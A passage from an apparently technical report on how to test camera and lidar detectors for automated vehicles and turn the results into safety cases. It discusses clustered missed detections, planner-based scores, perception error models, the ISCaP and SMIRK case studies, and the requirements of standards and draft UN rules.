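*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each result gets a weight equal to the condition's share of real encounters divided by its share of the tests. In the earlier fog example, testers might run 500 encounters in fog and 500 in other conditions. The weights are 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 for fog and 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 for the rest. The expected 100 misses in fog and 0.5 elsewhere then give (100 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.3%, the correct overall rate.

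Targeted testing saves the most tests when failures are concentrated in a rare condition that testers can identify. Suppose the detector misses half of all pedestrians in black on a wet road under a low sun, and this combination occurs in one of every 100,000 encounters. Random testing would produce one such miss per 200,000 encounters on average, while 100 targeted tests would produce about 50.

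These 50 misses correspond to five per million real encounters only if the figure of one in 100,000 is right. If the combination is ten times as common, the rate is 50 per million. If the targeted tests come from a simulator, the estimate also requires simulated images to cause misses as often as real ones, and the comparisons of synthetic and real fog give little reason to assume that they do. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind usually depend on validated simulation models or other detailed inputs. Weighting also cannot correct for a condition missing from the tests, because there are no results to weight.

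## From missed detections to vehicle behaviour

A bound on the miss rate limits how often a detector fails to detect a pedestrian or a sign. The number of resulting collisions depends on when the misses happen and how the rest of the vehicle handles them.

Suppose a car drives at 40 km/h towards a stopped car that comes into view 100 metres ahead. Its camera, at 10 frames a second, records about 90 frames over that distance. Three detectors each miss the stopped car in 14 of these frames, so they have the same recall. The first detector's misses are scattered, and the tracker fills the gaps. The second misses the car in the first 14 frames, so the track starts late, but about 80 metres still remain for braking. The third detects the car early and then misses it in 14 consecutive frames, starting 26 metres away. If the tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row, the stopped car disappears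 from the planner's input when it is 16 metres ahead.

The outcome now depends on how much margin the planner leaves for braking. A planner that brakes late, at 6 metres per second squared, needs 10.3 metres to stop and has not started to brake when the track disappears. Detection returns at 10.4 metres, but the tracker takes another three frames to confirm the object, and the vehicle hits the stopped car at about 22 km/h. A planner that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, starts at 20.6 metres, while the tracker is still predicting the stopped car's position. The vehicle loses a little speed before the track disappears, and if it brakes hard once the track returns, it stops about 20 centimetres short. If a radar had reported the stopped car throughout, the misses might have had no effect with either planner.

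### The chance of 14 misses in a row

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use a similar scenario, which they take from an existing template for safety cases. Their tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. They do not calculate how likely 14 misses in a row are, and the answer depends almost entirely on how the misses are distributed. In each row of this table, the detector misses 5% of frames on average:

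| Distribution of the misses | Chance that the detector misses 14 given frames |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% in every frame | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 90% in 1% of encounters, about 4.1% in the others | 0.2% |
| After each miss, a 90% chance of another | 1.3% |
| All frames in 5% of encounters, none in the others | 5% |

The first result is 0.05¹⁴. A fleet with a billion encounters a day would have such a run about once every 4.5 million years. The second is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴, or about one encounter in 440. Practically all the long runs come from the 1% of encounters that are difficult, perhaps because of a low sun or an unusual trailer. A test that reports only the average miss rate cannot distinguish between these four detectors.

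The calculation is for 14 particular frames, such as the last 14 before the car has to brake. At a miss rate of 90%, the detector misses the object in 14 consecutive frames somewhere in a 100-frame approach about 98% of the time, but a run of misses early in the approach may do no harm.

Assuming that misses are independent can overstate the risk as well as understate it. If one missed frame were enough to cause a crash, independent misses would be worse, because about 51% of 14-frame encounters would have at least one miss, compared with 5% if all the misses fell in the same encounters. With a tracker, clustered misses are worse, because single misses are harmless but long runs are dangerous. Salvi and colleagues avoid the question by treating any missed frame in the region ahead of the car as hazardous. This is cautious, but a detector that would be safe with a tracker may fail the test.

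Engineers can check for runs of missed detections by counting how often one miss follows another. If the detector misses 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the frame after a miss is also a miss 5% of the time. If the figure in recordings is 60%, a calculation that assumes independence is not valid. The check needs labelled video, since separate photographs contain no runs to count.

### Scores based on the planner

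The scores described earlier that weight objects by distance, speed or the geometry of a possible collision already bring an offline test closer to the hazard. An *offline test* uses stored images, so the detector's output has no effect on the next image. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, go a step further and measure how much the detector's errors change a plan. They run the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position the vehicle might occupy in the next few seconds. The score for each future moment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

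divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of a position given the true objects, *q* is its probability given the detected objects, and the sum is over all positions. If the detector's errors do not change the plan, the result is zero.

For example, a simplified planner might choose only between braking and continuing. With a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, it brakes with a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses her, that probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector misses a car driving away 120 metres ahead, the probability of braking might fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, which gives a divergence of about 0.0005.

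However, the measure gives an unnecessary stop the same score as a collision with a pedestrian. If the detector reports a pedestrian on a clear road, the same two distributions change places and the divergence is again 1.76. The score also depends on the planner. A planner that drives slowly near parked cars may barely change its plan when the detector misses a child between them, whereas a faster planner would change its plan more.

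In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier and colleagues tested how well offline scores predict driving performance by running 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes detection score, which combines AP with errors in position, size, orientation and velocity, correlated more strongly with driving performance than AP did. The researchers also advise against relying on planner-based scores alone. A manufacturer could repeat the comparison with its own planner and use whichever score best predicts how its vehicle drives.

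### Perturbing images while the vehicle drives

In a *closed-loop test*, the system's output steers a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next image, which cannot happen in a test on stored images. A small steering error can move the car towards the edge of the lane, where the view is less like the system's training images and the next error may be larger.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes software that intercepts each camera frame in a simulator, perturbs it and passes it to the driving system. It can also perturb stored datasets for offline tests of object detectors. The software includes 38 perturbations that treat each frame separately, such as noise and blur, and others that persist over time, such as drops that land on the lens, merge and slide down. The persistent ones are probably more useful for studying runs of misses, because a drop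 can hide the same object in many consecutive frames.

The perturbation must also be fast enough. At 30 frames a second, the software has 33.3 milliseconds per frame. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, an experiment with an earlier version of the software, left out zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds. With such a delay, the car might crash because the images arrived late.

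Neither half of this experiment tested an object detector. The offline half used SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on rendered street scenes. The closed-loop half used DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five intensities of each perturbation, or 50 runs per perturbation, in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. The table shows some of the results, with IoU here meaning the overlap between predicted and true pixel regions, averaged over the classes:

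| Perturbation | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, runs completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Impulse noise was among the most damaging perturbations offline but had almost no effect in simulated driving. Snow hardly affected the offline score but made the car fail in 70% of the Udacity runs. Across the 31 perturbations tested both offline and in simulation, the correlation between offline score and success rate, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.09 for Udacity and about −0.15 for Donkey Car. Even the success rates in the two simulators have a correlation of only about 0.30, which the study attributes mainly to differences in how the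 simulated cars move.

SegFormer and DAVE-2 do different jobs and were given different images, so these correlations do not prove that offline tests are useless. The comparison by Schreier and colleagues is better evidence on that question because it used the same detectors offline and on the simulated road. The low correlations do suggest that a manufacturer cannot assume that the perturbations that harm one model will also harm another. To find failures faster, the search function in the newer software ranks perturbations by the damage they did to DAVE-2 in 2,450 scenarios, so its ranking may be wrong for a system with an object detector.

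Counting completed runs can hide changes in driving. With Poisson noise, a type of random variation in pixel values, DAVE-2 completed every run in Udacity. But it drove about twice as fast, averaging 50 seconds per run instead of 97, and its position in the lane was less steady. This could be dangerous on a road with other traffic, even though the car stayed in its lane.

The study also retrained both models on perturbed data and tested them in simulated weather. In fog, SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 and DAVE-2's success rate in Udacity rose from 14% to 57%. In rain, the IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.65 and the success rate from 42% to 78%. Here the offline and closed-loop results improved together. Some of DAVE-2's gain may come from the extra roads in its training, because its success rate in normal weather also rose, from 64% to 78%. The largest reported improvement, from 5% to 85%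 under a dark sky, looks like a misprint. The results list seven failures before retraining, and the other rows imply 14 roads, so the 5% should probably be 50%.

### Lidar errors and predicted paths

Pham, Yang and Yang, in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, tested object detectors on lidar data instead of camera images. Their framework, SORBET, applies errors that a lidar can produce in normal operation. One test moved each measured point by at most 2 centimetres, the smallest error in the specifications of popular sensors. Another removed 60% of the points on each labelled object, roughly the effect of changing the object's colour from white to black.

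The offline half tested five detectors on the KITTI driving dataset. One of them came from Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Removing 60% of the points reduced the number of detected objects by 9.8% to 23.5%, depending on the detector. Apollo's detector found 20.1% fewer. The 2-centimetre shifts changed the number of detected objects by up to 17.5% and moved one detected object by as much as 2.3 metres.

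Pham and colleagues then studied the software that predicts where other road users will go. They took typical and extreme position errors from the first half of the study and applied them to the tracked positions of vehicles in other data, rather than connecting the detectors to the prediction software directly. They tested the prediction model Trajectron++ on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, and Apollo's own model in a simulator with a single scenario, in which another car drove alongside in the next lane.

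On average, the predicted paths moved by less than 0.3 metres. The largest 1% of changes were much bigger and depended on the timing of the errors. In one example, a sideways position error of 0.34 metres in every frame moved Trajectron++'s predicted final position by 0.34 metres. The same error in only every third frame moved it by 0.67 metres, probably because an intermittent error looks like a swerving car, while a constant one looks like a car in a slightly different place. Dropping a vehicle from one frame and reusing its previous position produced sideways changes of up to 9.77 metres.

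In Apollo, by contrast, a typical error of 6 centimetres in every frame moved the predicted final position by up to 1.14 metres, compared with 0.27 metres when the error came in every third frame. A car 1.73 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.935 metres on each side, so a shift of 1.14 metres would put it partly in the neighbouring lane. In the simulator, Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, but its planned path did not change.

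The study therefore traces errors only as far as prediction and leaves their effect on planning and control to future work. It also does not show whether the detector that loses the fewest objects offline leads to the safest driving, because no objects went missing for long in the second half. The 14 consecutive misses in the stopped-car scenario would need a separate test.

### Perception error models

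Running a detector on rendered images in every simulation is slow, and the images may not look real. A *perception error model* replaces the camera and detector with a statistical description of their errors. The simulator starts from the pedestrian's true position and uses the model to generate, at random, whether the vehicle detects her and how accurately. The simulations with altered stop signs used a simple model of this kind.

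Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build such a model for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into ranges and measure how often the detector finds the obstacle in each range.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each detection rate.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes within the range, using a curve fitted to all the data.
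4. Combine the intervals with a model of the car's motion and brakes, and calculate the lowest and highest probability that it avoids a collision.

For example, a detector might find the obstacle in 950 of 1,000 frames between 30 and 35 metres. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 93.5% to 96.3%. If the fitted curve changes by three percentage points over those 5 metres, the interval widens to between 90.5% and 99.3%. Narrower distance ranges need less widening, but each contains fewer frames, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with.

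The team tried this with the detector YOLO11 in CARLA. To build the model, they collected 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a constant speed. They then let the car brake on its own in 500 further runs, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It crashed in 330 of them. The full method's range for the crash probability was consistent with this result for every width of distance range they tried. An older method that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never gave a range containing the true probability. Leaving out only the widening step worked for narrow distance ranges but not for wide ones.

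The high crash rate is weak evidence about cars on sale, because this car had no tracker and so stopped braking whenever the detector missed the obstacle in a frame.

A more serious limitation is that the model makes the chance of a detection depend only on the car's current state, mainly its distance from the obstacle, and not on whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 frames as independent, although they come from only 500 approaches. Assuming independence did no visible harm in the experiment, perhaps because the obstacle was always the same red car and the approaches differed little. On real roads, some cars are much harder to detect than others. If the model used the average detection rate for all of them and the simulated car had a tracker, the simulation would almost never produce the run of misses that causes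 the crash.

Engineers can build this dependence into an error model by drawing the difficulty of each encounter once, at the start, and keeping it for all frames. They can also make a miss more likely after a previous one, or replay whole recorded sequences of detections and misses. All three methods need data from many separate encounters. If only one encounter in 100 is difficult, 500 encounters contain about five difficult ones, too few to estimate how long the misses last.

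### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* specifies, without using probabilities, the set of outputs that the perception system may produce in each true situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions. *Conformance* means that the system's real output is in this set for every situation and environment the contract covers. *Correctness* means that if the vehicle is in a safe state, the controller will take it to another safe state given any output in the set. If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in a safe state is still safe after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

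The argument holds even if the errors come in the worst possible order, so they do not have to be independent. But a single output outside the set can invalidate it.

Suppose a contract allows an error of 10% in the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the system reports 33 metres, the true distance could be from 30 to 36.7 metres, because 1.1 × 30 and 0.9 × 36.7 both give 33. A cautious controller acts as if the distance were 30 metres.

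Miao and colleagues used this idea in a simulated cruise control system that finds the vehicle ahead with YOLO and the lane with a network called LaneNet. As the car drives, their software works out which true states could have produced the current reading and passes the riskiest one to the controller. It prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe. In the corrected scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average to complete its task. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to readings outside the set that the software had learned from data. Conformance is as hard to establish as a low miss rate because it also rests on a finite number of tests.

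A complete miss is harder to handle than a wrong distance. If the contract allows the detector to report nothing for any length of time when a car is 20 metres ahead, no controller can meet the correctness condition without also braking on an empty road. For the stopped-car scenario, a more useful contract would allow at most eight consecutive misses within a certain distance. The tracker would then never lose a car it had already started to track. Testers could look for runs of nine misses in recorded encounters. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the share of encounters that break the contract.

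Both error models and contracts can also become invalid when the environment changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure this. They build a model with a range for each error probability, like that of Cleaveland and colleagues, and calculate a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges.

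Suppose the system is at least 95% likely to be safe whenever the ranges hold, and new data give a 90% probability that they hold in another city. The probability that the system is safe there is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the new data come from fog and the detection rate at 40 metres has dropped from 95% to 70%, the probability that the ranges hold may be close to zero. The lower limit then also falls close to zero, even if the vehicle does drive safely. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated task, in which a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, and it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. They did not test it on object detection in traffic, where a manufacturer would also have to decide which differences between two cities to measure.

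## What a passed test supports in a safety case

In the safety case, a manufacturer has to explain how its detector tests support the claim that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence*, such as a test result, establishes facts people can trust. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

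Suppose the maker of a shuttle bus with a top speed of 40 km/h claims that, in fog with a visibility of at least 150 metres, its detector finds a pedestrian in the bus's path from at least 40 metres away in 99% of encounters. The maker chose 40 metres because the bus needs about 37 metres to stop on a wet road. The evidence is a test of 600 encounters in fog, in which the detector found the pedestrian too late once. This supports an upper bound of about 0.8% on the rate of late detections, with 95% confidence. The argument is that the 600 encounters are a fair sample of those the bus will have on the road.

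The argument also relies on *assumptions*, which the manufacturer takes as given in this part of the safety case. One is that the brakes work, and another is that the bus on the road uses the same confidence threshold as the bus in the test.

A *defeater* is a reason why the claim may be false or its support may fail. If the detector is late for five of the next 100 pedestrians in fog, that counts directly against the claim. If annotators deleted the labels of people hidden by fog, the evidence is unreliable. If all 600 encounters took place on two foggy mornings, the test result may be correct, but the argument fails because two mornings are not a fair sample of fog. The manufacturer has to answer each defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim.

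### Connecting crashes to frames

The hardest part of the argument is usually the step from claims about the detector to claims about the vehicle. *The missing link*, by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, illustrates this with an earlier safety-case template. One sample claim in the template is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. Another is that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detector's 87% rate affects the vehicle's crash rate.

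The team's own template, the *Integration Safety Case for Perception* (ISCaP), fills this gap in five steps:

1. Set an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, assuming that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.
2. Divide these crashes by *hazardous misperception pattern*. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would make the vehicle do something dangerous in it.
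3. Split the limit for each pattern into three factors: how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows.
4. Divide the rate of the errors by viewing condition, such as rain or a crowded street, and weight each condition by its frequency.
5. Express the sequence of errors in terms of errors in single frames, which testers can count.

Two formulas connect the limits:

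limit for all crashes = remainder + sum of the limits for all patterns

limit for one pattern = scenario rate × error-sequence rate × crash rate

The remainder covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The team suggests estimating it from a US classification of crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The other 0.6% could be a basis for the estimate, but only if automated vehicles crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers.

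The fifth step depends on why the errors occur. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle waiting to turn left misjudges the speed of an oncoming car because the detector repeatedly gets the car's position wrong. According to the paper, it is reasonable to treat these errors as independent if rain causes them. If the car's reflective surface causes them, they will continue in every frame, and the calculation needs a different formula.

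### A case study of a stopped car

The team worked through one pattern for PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar data instead of camera images. The test data come from KITTI and show a small German city on clear summer days. In the scenario, the detector stops detecting a stationary car while the vehicle is braking for it.

A crash takes at least 14 misses, as in the similar scenario from Salvi and colleagues. The ISCaP team derived this figure from physical calculations and simulation. Comfortable braking from 40 km/h lasts about 55 frames, so the error sequence is at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in 55 frames.

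The team expected more misses in crowded scenes, which it defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and calculated the two conditions separately:

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
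| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two bounds by their shares gives 0.973 × 0.0000115 + 0.043 × 0.00206, or about 0.0001. At most one approach to a stopped car in 10,000 should therefore contain the dangerous sequence of misses. The team cautiously assumed that there is a stopped car at every junction, that junctions are 500 metres apart and that every such sequence ends in a crash. The vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the scenario rate is 1.11 ÷ 500, or about 0.0022 per frame. The limit for the pattern is then:

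0.0022 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.00000022 per frame

Because the system processes ten frames a second, this limit amounts to one crash in about 126 hours of driving, or roughly 5,000 km. The real rate may be far lower because the assumptions are cautious, but the calculation does not show that it is.

Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the limit, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The upper bound for crowded scenes is high because there were only 67 test frames. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5%, the upper bound would have been 5.9% and the limit for the whole pattern would have been about nine times lower. To improve the result, an engineer should therefore collect more crowded scenes before working on the detector. The template has the practical advantage of showing where the uncertainty came from, which an average score would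 not have done.

### Which steps rest on data

John Rushby, a computer scientist whom the ISCaP team cites, proposed that the internal steps of a safety case should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Generalising from tests then happens only at the lowest level, where claims meet evidence. In ISCaP, the steps divide as follows:

| Step | What supports it |
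|---|---|
| Adding up the patterns and the remainder | Deduction, from the rules of probability |
| The size of the remainder | Hazard analysis and crash statistics |
| Multiplying the three factors | Deduction |
| No crash without at least 14 misses | Physical calculation and simulation |
| A crash after every such sequence | A cautious assumption |
| How often the scenario arises | An assumption here, traffic data in a real case |
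| Weighting by viewing condition | Deduction |
| How common each condition is | A count of scenes in KITTI |
| From single misses to 14 misses | Deduction, if misses are independent |
| The miss rate per frame | Tests on labelled frames |

The weakest part of the case study is its assumption that misses are independent, which the team says does not suit unusual cars. If one stopped car in 1,000 went entirely undetected, the dangerous sequence would occur in at least 0.1% of approaches, ten times the calculated limit. The deduction would still be valid but would rest on a false premise.

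The case study also leaves the remainder blank, so its result is a limit for only one crash pattern. Within that pattern, it considers only missed cars and assumes the system correctly judges the position and speed of every car it detects.

A manufacturer can keep most of the safety case's structure when it retrains the detector. The scenarios, viewing conditions and formulas stay the same, and testers only have to measure the new detector's error rates. If a new tracker loses an object after fewer missed frames, engineers must also recalculate how many misses lead to a crash.

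### The SMIRK safety case

ISCaP largely assumes that the test data are of good quality. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, addresses data quality in the safety case. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and the model's use in the complete system. Developers who follow it produce 34 documents and other items, including test results and a log of erroneous behaviour.

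In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. This second check, called a *safety cage*, is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, which is emergency braking for something that is not a pedestrian.

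The ODD is deliberately small. SMIRK drives on a straight rural road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The team set numerical requirements for the detector and the safety cage together, and tested them on 208,884 images that the developers had not used:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 94.4% |
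| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.015% |
| More than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 2.3% |
| Position error of at most 50 cm within 80 m | 12.8 cm at most |
| At least 10 images per second | 51.6 ms for the slowest image |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but it fails the one in the fourth row. That requirement, as written, is that 99% of the sequences have no more than one miss. The test report uses a threshold of 97% instead, and SMIRK reached 97.7%. The misses also cluster. 2.3% of the sequences had more than one miss, compared with about 0.4% if the same number of misses had been spread independently over the images.

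Without the safety cage, the detector would have failed the requirement on false detections, at a rate of 0.21% per image. The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the additional misses involved one figure, a male road worker. Over all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman in the test set rose only from 74 to 87. The training data contained no one in work clothes, which may be why the cage treated him as an unfamiliar object. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for the worker at all.

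The paper describes children as the most difficult group to detect, although most of the children the detector missed were more than 80 metres away. An assessor who reads only the requirements table would not notice the problem with the road worker, because the average for all pedestrians is well within the limit.

The size of the test set is also misleading. One requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but the 208,884 images show only three human figures: the woman, the road worker and a boy.

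The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity every time, and the car stopped or avoided the pedestrian in 23 scenarios. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at almost full speed. In the other, braking reduced the impact speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Neither collision violates the main safety requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, but both would violate a requirement to avoid collisions.

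SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 further scenarios in which the object was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. The team notes that a simulator limits the value of such tests because nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it. On a real road, the system would encounter dogs, bins, posters and shadows.

Borg and colleagues claim that their safety case is complete and that its evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in this simulator. The missed requirement is a reason to doubt that the evidence is sufficient, and anyone can check this because the team published everything. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one, and they expect the stages on data and deployment to change most. They also leave out deliberate attacks and pedestrians who are sitting or lying on the road.

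### What the standards and the UN rules require

None of the main standards specifies a miss rate or average precision that a detector must meet. ISO 21448 requires tests in known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones, but as Borg and colleagues point out, each organisation must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. Its introduction states that uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly, so it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The specification instead explains how to build an assurance argument for each project, including how to choose metrics and thresholds and how to re-evaluate the argument during operation. The 0.90 in the BSI stop-sign example is therefore an illustration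 and not a limit for other detectors.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the safety case has to address, but it does not set pass/fail criteria for safety.

The UN rules of 24 June 2026 take a similar approach. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the regulation as number 185, covering the approval of vehicles with regard to their automated driving systems. A companion text, the draft Global Technical Regulation, provides a basis for national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft requires a safety case, tests that support it, a safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single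 performance metric.

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The general standard of performance is still that automated driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. That standard applies to how the vehicle drives, so a manufacturer cannot meet it by comparing a detector with people on a set of foggy photographs.

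The rules affect how a manufacturer can use synthetic fog, because virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If a fog generator's formula is valid only by day, the manufacturer would have to list night scenes as a limitation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft with more detailed advice on evidence, which should help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules in the same way.

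The rules set no pass mark for detectors, so two manufacturers can choose different limits and both comply if they can justify them. Each limit can then fit the vehicle and its ODD, but safety also depends heavily on the quality of the argument and on the people who assess it.

### Can a safety case be trusted?

Some safety engineers think this is too much to ask of a written argument. Nancy Leveson of MIT warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

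In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review later found that the people who wrote it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

Another objection is that nobody measures how much confidence the whole argument justifies. Suppose a claim about fog depends on ten premises, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 50%. A safety case may therefore support its main claim only weakly, even when each premise is convincing. The ISCaP team used confidence intervals for some of its numbers but acknowledges that confidence needs more systematic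 treatment throughout the argument.

Defenders of safety cases answer that an explicit argument at least lets reviewers find the weak premise. They recommend recording defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) alongside the claims themselves, so that looking for them becomes part of the work. The safety-case template by Bloomfield and colleagues, discussed in *The missing link*, takes this approach. Defenders also want reviewers who have no stake in the outcome.

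SMIRK partly supports both sides. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and engineers who had not developed the model tested it, yet the published paper still contains the mismatch between 99% and 97%. A reader can find it in a few minutes because the requirement, the test and the result are all public. If the manufacturer had published only an overall verdict, nobody outside the project could have found the mistake.

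Independent review is therefore most useful when the reviewers can see the raw results and are asked to find a failure. An assessor could ask the manufacturer for a list of defeaters that it investigated and could not dismiss, and treat an empty list as a sign that the manufacturer probably did not search thoroughly.

### An audit of a fog claim

Suppose the maker of the shuttle bus summarises its tests in one sentence: "The detector is robust to fog." Its evidence is that mean average precision fell only from 0.60 to 0.57 when it added synthetic fog to 2,000 clear images. This supports a claim about the average score on those images. To get from there to the claim that the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in time, and from that to safe driving in fog, the manufacturer needs several more premises:

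| Added premise | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The images cover fog down to a visibility of 150 metres | Contrast of objects at known distances in the finished images |
| Late detections are as rare as the score suggests | A count of late detections at the bus's own threshold, by distance and class |
| Real fog causes no more late detections than synthetic fog | Recordings in real fog with the bus's camera and measured visibility |
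| The test resembles the bus's route | Records of dates, places, light and types of pedestrian |
| The result is not due to luck | 600 independent encounters with at most one late detection |
| The bus stops if the detector finds the pedestrian in time | Closed-loop tests with the real tracker, planner and wet-road braking |
| The bus does not continue in thicker fog | Tests of the fog monitor on both sides of the 150-metre limit |
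| The bus on the road has the tested detector | Records of the software version, threshold and camera settings |

Average precision does not depend on the bus's confidence threshold, so the assessor should ask how many detections were late before discussing whether a loss of 0.03 is acceptable. The manufacturer also needs to state separate limits for adults and children.

The premise about real fog is probably the hardest to support, because synthetic fog predicted real performance so badly in the comparisons described earlier. A small sample of real recordings could disprove the premise but not confirm it. To claim 99%, the manufacturer needs about 300 encounters in real fog without a late detection, or strong evidence that the synthetic images are at least as difficult as real fog.

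Even 600 real encounters may not be enough if they come from only a few foggy days, because encounters in the same fog are not independent. The assessor should ask how many separate days and places the recordings cover, and whether any were made at night.

Detecting a pedestrian at 40 metres helps only if the detector does not then lose her. The closed-loop tests should therefore include long runs of misses from real recordings. They should also include pedestrians who step out from behind a parked car at 20 metres. The detector claim excludes these pedestrians because they are not visible at 40 metres, so the safety case must cover them elsewhere, perhaps through a lower speed in fog.

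The fog monitor can matter as much as the detector. Suppose 10% of foggy encounters take place in fog thicker than the limit, where the detector is late 20% of the time. In the other 90%, it is late 0.8% of the time. If the monitor recognises thick fog and stops the bus in 95% of cases, the overall rate of late detections while the bus is driving is:

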